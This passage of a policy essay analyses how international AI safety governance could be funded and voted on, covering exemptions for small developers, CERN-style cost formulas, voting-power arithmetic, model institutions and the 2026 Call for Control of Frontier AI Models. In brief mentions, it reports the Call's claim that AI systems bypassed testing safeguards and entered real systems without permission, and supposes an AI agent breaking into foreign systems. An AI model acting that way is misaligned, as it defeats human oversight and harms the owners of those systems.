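Supporters of exemptions fear that safety rules will protect the companies that already lead. A new developer might offer customers a safer product, or at least keep them from depending on one company, but only if it survives its first few years. Research on privacy law provides some evidence for this fear. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the EU began enforcing the GDPR, and that the supplier market became about 17 percent more concentrated. Google gained relative to its smaller rivals. Those suppliers handled personal data for other companies, so the result may not carry over to developers of AI models, but it shows that customers sometimes respond to legal risk by choosing a large supplier.

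Most small AI companies also create little additional risk. A business that adapts an existing model to sort invoices doesn't need to investigate whether the model could help make a pathogen. Requiring such businesses to do so would take up scarce evaluators' time and produce thousands of nearly identical reports.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that compute is only a rough proxy for danger. By Epoch AI's estimates, several Chinese open-weight models from around the start of 2026 were trained with about half the compute of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which is 10^25 FLOP. Yet these developers' models are only months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, but somebody has to notice the model first. California's law doesn't allow such designations, although the legislature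 can change the law's threshold.

The gap will widen if training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. By then, a developer could reproduce today's most dangerous models and remain below both thresholds. A revenue test has a similar weakness because it can miss a dangerous model that its developer gives away.

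Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different duties. Excusing a small company from quarterly paperwork reduces safety only slightly, but excusing it from testing a model with advanced cyber skills could reduce safety a great deal, especially if the company plans to publish the model's parameters. A better law would use a cheap screening test to decide which models need expensive tests, regardless of the developer's size.

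Governments could also pay for the expensive tests. If each test cost $200,000 and a public institute tested 20 models from small developers each year, the bill would be $4 million, about 5 percent of the British institute's planned budget. A small developer would avoid the fixed cost of testing but would still have to correct the problems the testers found. The subsidy should end once the company can afford its own tests, because after that taxpayers would be helping a successful business compete.

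### CERN's formula and payment in kind

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has shared its costs by formula since the 1950s. Its convention bases each member's contribution on net national income, the amount a country's residents earn in a year minus the wear on buildings and machinery. CERN averages the figures over three years so one bad year doesn't suddenly change a country's bill. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the total.

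The convention also lets CERN's governing council set a maximum share for any member and take special circumstances into account. A maximum prevents the laboratory from depending too heavily on one government, but the other members have to make up the difference. In the invented regime, an income formula charges A $80 million, B $16 million and C $4 million. If A's share can't exceed half, B and C must divide the other $50 million in proportion to their incomes. B then pays $40 million and C pays $10 million, as much as C would have paid under the benefit principle. CERN avoids such large shifts because no member's economy dwarfs all the others, but an AI regime that included the United States would face them.

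No AI institute yet charges its partners in this way. UK AISI's Alignment Project depends on what each partner chooses to give. Canada's institute signed a C$1 million partnership with UK AISI to fund alignment research, an amount equal to roughly 2 percent of the project's £27 million. Voluntary funding is quick to arrange, but it can't be relied on for something that has to run every year, such as an inspectorate.

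A member can also contribute in kind, with equipment, computing time or staff. The United States isn't a member of CERN, but in 1997 it agreed to contribute $531 million towards the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors, much of it as magnets and other parts from American laboratories and universities. Legislatures find this easier to approve because the money supports jobs at home. Contributing in kind may also be the only way for a poor country to provide something substantial.

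In-kind contributions are hard to value. Suppose C lends 20 testers instead of paying its $4 million. They earn $50,000 each at home, but equally skilled testers would cost the regime $200,000 each. Valuing them at their salaries would cover a quarter of C's bill, while valuing them at what they save the regime would cover all of it, even though C spends only $1 million. The second method seems fairer if the regime needs them, but C's own institute must then manage without 20 experienced people. Cloud credits, by contrast, can be overvalued if the company that gives them counts them at list price.

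ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, assigns a fixed value in advance to each component its members supply. The supplying member bears any extra cost, so it can't inflate its contribution by overspending. But members still have to deliver parts that work together. In 2022 ITER reported defects in sections of its vacuum vessel and in the cooling pipes of its thermal shields, and the repairs delayed assembly. An AI regime would have similar trouble if it received incompatible chips from one member and untrained inspectors from another. The regime should therefore collect enough cash to pay its core staff and give credit only for contributions it has requested.

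## Who decides: seats, votes and informal influence

Germany pays about a fifth of CERN's budget but has one vote on its governing council, the same as every other member. Giving more to a shared institution may therefore not give a country more formal control over it, though the country may gain influence in other ways.

A formal vote lets a party help pass or block a decision. Agenda-setting means choosing which questions come up, in what order and in what words. Expertise gives a party influence when the people voting can't judge a question themselves and follow its advice.

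### Why a share of votes isn't a share of power

Suppose an AI safety council has 100 votes. Two leading states, A and B, hold 40 each, and a bloc of other countries holds 20 and always votes together. If a decision needs 51 votes, any two of the three can pass it. The bloc's 20 votes give it as much voting power as A's 40, because both need exactly one partner to reach 51.

The Banzhaf index measures how often a party's vote is decisive, meaning that a winning combination of parties would lose without it. At a threshold of 51, the winning combinations are A and B, A and the bloc, B and the bloc, and all three together. Each party is decisive in the two pairs it belongs to, but none is decisive when all three agree, because any two would still win. Each party therefore has two of the six decisive votes, or a third of the power.

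If a measure needs 61 votes to pass, A and the bloc together fall one vote short, as do B and the bloc. A measure passes only when A and B both support it, and they don't need the bloc's votes, so the bloc is never decisive.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a decision | Power of A | Power of B | Power of the bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 60 | Any two of the three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 61 to 80 | A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
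| 81 to 100 | Only all three together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 61 votes leaves the bloc with no power, although it still has 20 votes. If the threshold is above 80, the bloc again has a third of the power, but it can only block decisions. At a threshold of 51, it could also help one leading state pass a decision against the other's wishes.

From 1958 to 1973 Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, but its vote could never change the result when a decision needed a qualified majority of 12. It would have mattered only if the other members had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

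The index treats every combination as equally likely, which is rarely true. At a threshold of 51, the bloc decides nearly every question if A and B almost never agree, and hardly any if they almost always do. A third country's power in a council with the United States and China would depend heavily on how often those two disagreed.

The bloc also has to hold together. Suppose it consists of five countries with four votes each. At a threshold of 51, a leading state needs three of them, so the result is the same whether they vote separately or all follow the bloc's majority. At 60, it needs all five, and if they vote separately, any one of them can block the decision by voting against it. If they have agreed to follow their majority, the support of three is enough, because the other two must vote with them.

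### Setting the agenda and supplying the expertise

The chair of a meeting can sometimes determine the outcome without voting, by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose A, B and the bloc choose by majority what a joint institute should test next year. A ranks cyber skills first, then biology, then agents. B ranks biology first, then agents, then cyber skills, and the bloc ranks agents first, then cyber skills, then biology. In votes between two options, cyber skills beat biology, biology beats agents, and agents beat cyber skills. If the chair puts cyber skills against biology first and then the winner against agents, agents win. If the chair starts with biology against agents, cyber skills win. This works only until the others notice and start voting tactically.

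Expertise often matters before anyone votes. Singapore had no formal authority over Kenya in the 2025 joint tests, but it wrote the guides that reviewers used to judge which replies were acceptable. A government that wants different rules has to produce a better draft, which takes specialists and time. Smaller countries can gain a lot this way, as long as they keep access to new models.

### Four ways to design the institution

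*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, proposes a draft treaty governed by an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The council can expand, but the proposal keeps the number of parties needed to change the agreement small so that it can respond quickly.

Other countries would have a lot at stake. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also bans keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A university in a third country could therefore have inspectors in its computer room under rules that two other governments control.

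The draft anticipates adding states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" to the council. The Netherlands might earn a seat because chipmakers need its lithography machines, but Kenya would be unlikely to earn one by lending more testers. This design gives a country that wants a seat a reason to acquire leverage instead of contributing. The other benefits of joining that the proposal mentions are security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and countries that stay out could face sanctions.

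*Votes by investment.* Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, gave larger investors more votes. The United States began with about 61 percent of the investment. Under the permanent agreement, in force from 1973, each member's investment share depended on how much it used the satellites, and its votes were based on that share, up to 40 percent. An important decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors regardless of their shares. Many small investors could therefore, in principle, use the second rule to overrule the largest one.

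Investors also earned a return on their money, so a larger contribution brought both income and votes. But more votes don't always bring more power. If A and B split the rest of the votes equally and a decision needs two-thirds, the bloc has no power with either 20 or 33 percent of the votes. With 34 percent, it has 60 percent of the power, because A and B can no longer pass anything without it. This example leaves out the rule about four governors. A contributor should therefore check the thresholds before paying for a few more votes.

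Forethought has suggested Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. Money and computing time would convert easily into voting shares, but the members would have to decide how much a set of Swahili test questions or a warning about a dangerous fault was worth. If they counted only money and computing time, countries that supply knowledge would get too few votes.

*Seats for technical leaders.* The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, has a 35-member Board of Governors. Each year the outgoing board reserves seats for the ten members it considers most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of the agency's eight world regions has no member among those ten, the board also reserves a seat for the most advanced member in that region. The agency's general conference elects the rest. Every governor has one vote.

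A country can earn a seat on the IAEA board by improving its technology, without winning an election, but further improvement earns it no extra votes. It needs to lead only its own region, a rule that would help a country such as Kenya if an AI agency copied it. The choice of members is partly political, however. In 1977 the board gave Africa's reserved seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear industry but was isolated because of apartheid. An AI safety agency would also have to decide whether "advanced" meant building powerful models or testing them well, since the first definition would reward the countries that create most of the risk.

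In the fourth design, an American-led partnership, the United States keeps the final decision and its allies contribute in return for benefits. If the United States held 52 of 100 votes and decisions needed 51, the allies would have no voting power, however they divided the other 48. They would gain more by negotiating for access, contracts or early notice than for votes.

The F-35 fighter programme gave partner countries a say over the design roughly in line with what they paid. Britain paid about $2 billion towards development and was the only partner in the top tier, while Italy and the Netherlands paid less and were in the second. Partners' companies could also compete for the work. The United States still ran the programme, and it removed Turkey in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system.

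In AI, the closest existing group is Pax Silica, whose supply-chain accord Singapore signed on 15 November 2026. A day later the United States tightened its chip export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipping such chips to Singapore, despite its signature, or to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now requires a licence unless the company involved has its headquarters in the United States.

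| Design | Who decides | What a contributor gains by giving more |
|---|---|---|
| US–China council | The United States and China at first | Possibly a seat, if it has power or leverage over AI development |
| Intelsat | Members, with votes weighted by investment | More votes and income, but more power only at certain thresholds |
| IAEA board | 35 governors with one vote each | A seat, if its technology leads the world or its region |
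| American-led partnership | The United States | Access, contracts and consultation, which the United States can withdraw |

None of the four directly rewards a country for making AI safer. A new agency could reserve some seats for the countries whose testers found the most confirmed faults, or whose reports led to the most repairs. Members would then have a reason to send their best people, although they might argue over which faults counted.

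### The bodies that exist now

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which does not include China, appears to take no formal votes. Britain's role as coordinator helps it shape the agenda but gives it no power over the other nine members. The network's joint guidance covers points on which the members agree, individual members can publish their own papers on other questions, and nobody has to follow any of it. This arrangement makes agreement easier and gives the most influence to the institutes that do the most work.

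The United Nations has a broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members serve as individuals. They can report evidence but can't tell governments what to do. No more than two members may share a nationality, so the United States and China can't dominate the panel through numbers.

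The panel issued its first thematic brief around the time of the General Assembly in September. According to the Arabic-language news site Elbalad, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and invited outside experts, including staff from frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to take part in the panel's work. A national safety institute could therefore influence the panel by supplying test results, even if its country has no member on it. It is too early to say whether governments will act on what the panel writes. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, name the panel in warning of a "hollowness risk" among new AI governance mechanisms. They also warn of fragmentation, in which regimes led by the G7 and by China adopt different standards.

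Third countries have even less say in the new dialogue between the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents and a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The planned exchange of testing methods would cover models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The International Network does similar work.

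The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told APEC that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel in the following days.

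The clearest result so far concerns military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on guardrails, but neither government appears to have confirmed it. No separate session of the dialogue seems to have become public by early December. The presidents were likely to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami that month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

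No publicly known arrangement gives a third country a role in the dialogue. This may be reasonable for messages during a crisis, when a third participant could delay or leak them. It is harder to justify for incidents that affect other countries. If an American AI agent broke into systems in both China and Malaysia, Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing within hours, while Kuala Lumpur would be left to find out by itself. The two governments could solve this without giving up any control by promising to pass warnings on to every affected country.

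### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Third countries have tried to get a say. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. It notes that capable AI systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission, and says that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control.

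*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes three demands. First, companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Second, governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Third, UN members should explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

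Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the text doesn't explain how members would vote, who would pay or what would happen after a threshold was crossed. It calls for mandatory tests without naming an authority to require them. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

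Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

| Region | Signatories at the launch |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, and the European Commission |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore |
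| Middle East | Bahrain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Americas | Canada |

The list remains open but doesn't seem to have grown. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, but may have counted Finland twice. Chatham House still counted 20 countries and the EU in October.

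The United States and China didn't sign the Call, which gives no reason for their absence. Britain, France, Japan, India, South Korea and Brazil didn't sign either. Only five of the ten members of the International Network, who test models together, signed it (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore). The signatories span several continents and very different political systems, which gives the Call some weight as an expression of international opinion, but they don't include the governments with the most power over frontier developers.

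Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, seems to see the Call as a first step. He said countries must keep finding practical ways to "build common ground and bring more countries along", according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. His digital minister, Josephine Teo, added that practical work had to back up such cooperation, and pointed to the work of Singapore's own safety institute. Guterres endorsed exploring a new institution, but UN members don't appear to have started negotiating one by early December.

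Leading developers instead signed President Macron's November declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral joined them and that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms. Mistral's signature is notable because the company had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Developers seem more willing to sign a voluntary text than a call for mandatory tests, but a promised shutdown mechanism gives little assurance until someone outside the company checks that it works.

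### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain did not join the Call but wants to broker an agreement of its own. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He hoped for one set of global principles and standards, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*.

On 30 November Burnham gave a parliamentary committee more details. He wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit there on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four principles: humans should be able to notice problems with AI systems and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how well companies manage risks, and AI should benefit the public. The first three overlap heavily with the Call, but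 Burnham's list doesn't mention a new international institution.

The UK AI Security Institute, a technical body with no vote in the G20, has helped to set the agenda for the group's next president. It was due to publish proposed international technical standards before the Miami summit, which would give other governments a British draft to work from. Burnham also relied on a letter in which the institute said, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The letter added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

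The chair of the G20 has considerable informal power because it organises the meetings, proposes the topics and invites guests. In November 2025 Trump even said he would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the Miami summit. But the G20 normally decides by consensus, so the United States and China can each block a compact. Of the group's 21 members, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Türkiye and the EU have signed the Call. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use its presidency to lead, but only with both AI superpowers on board.

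enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report, quotes a senior figure close to the government who favours another route, something like a coalition of the willing. Another said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. According to the report, Britain would probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin with private talks, and few people knew what form the compact would take.

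A coalition of willing countries could agree on tests and incident reports without American consent, and companies operating in those countries might cooperate. If neither the United States nor China joined, however, Burnham would have an agreement much like the Call, with a few more signatories. He could gain more by persuading Washington to accept one narrow commitment, such as promptly warning foreign governments when an AI agent has entered their systems. Trump has rejected global regulation, but a duty to warn allies would be a small addition to what his administration is already discussing with China.

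Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the 2027 summit. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had called the week before for more international cooperation in testing new models. Institutes can do much of this cooperative testing without a compact.

### A small agreement or a broad one

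Supporters of an agreement with few parties worry mainly about delay, because each additional party with a veto can hold up a decision while AI capabilities keep advancing. The November 2025 proposal puts the United States and China in charge because they lead AI development and any deal needs their consent.

Suppose a new danger requires a quick change to the rules, and each government has an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing to it within a month. If only two governments need to agree, the chance that the change passes in that time is 81 percent. If twenty must all agree, it falls to 12 percent. But if the twenty-member body needs agreement from only the two leading states and two-thirds of the other eighteen, the chance is still almost 81 percent. Much of the delay blamed on large membership may therefore come from requiring unanimity. Under the two-thirds rule, any seven of the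 eighteen could block a change, so third countries would have real power without each having a veto.

Supporters of a broad agreement emphasise legitimacy, meaning that governments accept a rule as rightfully made even when they would have preferred a different one. An AI agreement would need customs checks, inspections and prosecutions in many countries, and a government that had no part in writing the rules may enforce them slowly or help its own companies get round them. The November 2025 proposal estimates that a US–China halt without global enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up, but it argues that the two superpowers could attract or pressure nearly everyone else into joining.

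The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is evidence both for and against letting a small group write the rules. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it in less than two weeks, and more than 100 other countries joined later. Most states accepted that each of the three original parties kept a veto over amendments. But France and China, the two countries most likely to break the ban, were building their own nuclear arsenals and stayed out, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

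Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If they are right, the negotiating governments will have little time to write rules and will probably use whatever text is ready. A third country could then have more influence through a well-tested draft than through a seat, provided that someone at the negotiations knew about the draft.

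AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks governments should act without waiting for a new agreement. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says a worldwide deal would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing AI and computer-crime laws against developers. He wants executives to face prison and companies fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. But stricter enforcement depends on the American government, which opposes global regulation, and European law can't reach a Chinese developer that does no business in Europe.

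A treaty could also assign some decisions to a small group of states and others to a broad one. A council of a few states might be able to suspend a dangerous training run for 60 days, after which the suspension would lapse unless a wider assembly confirmed it. The council could act on the day of an emergency, but no emergency rule could become permanent without the votes of countries outside it. The United States and China would still have to agree to this, and they might demand a veto in the assembly as well. Third countries could then ask for a fixed share of the inspectors and copies of every inspection report, so that they could at least judge whether an emergency was real.
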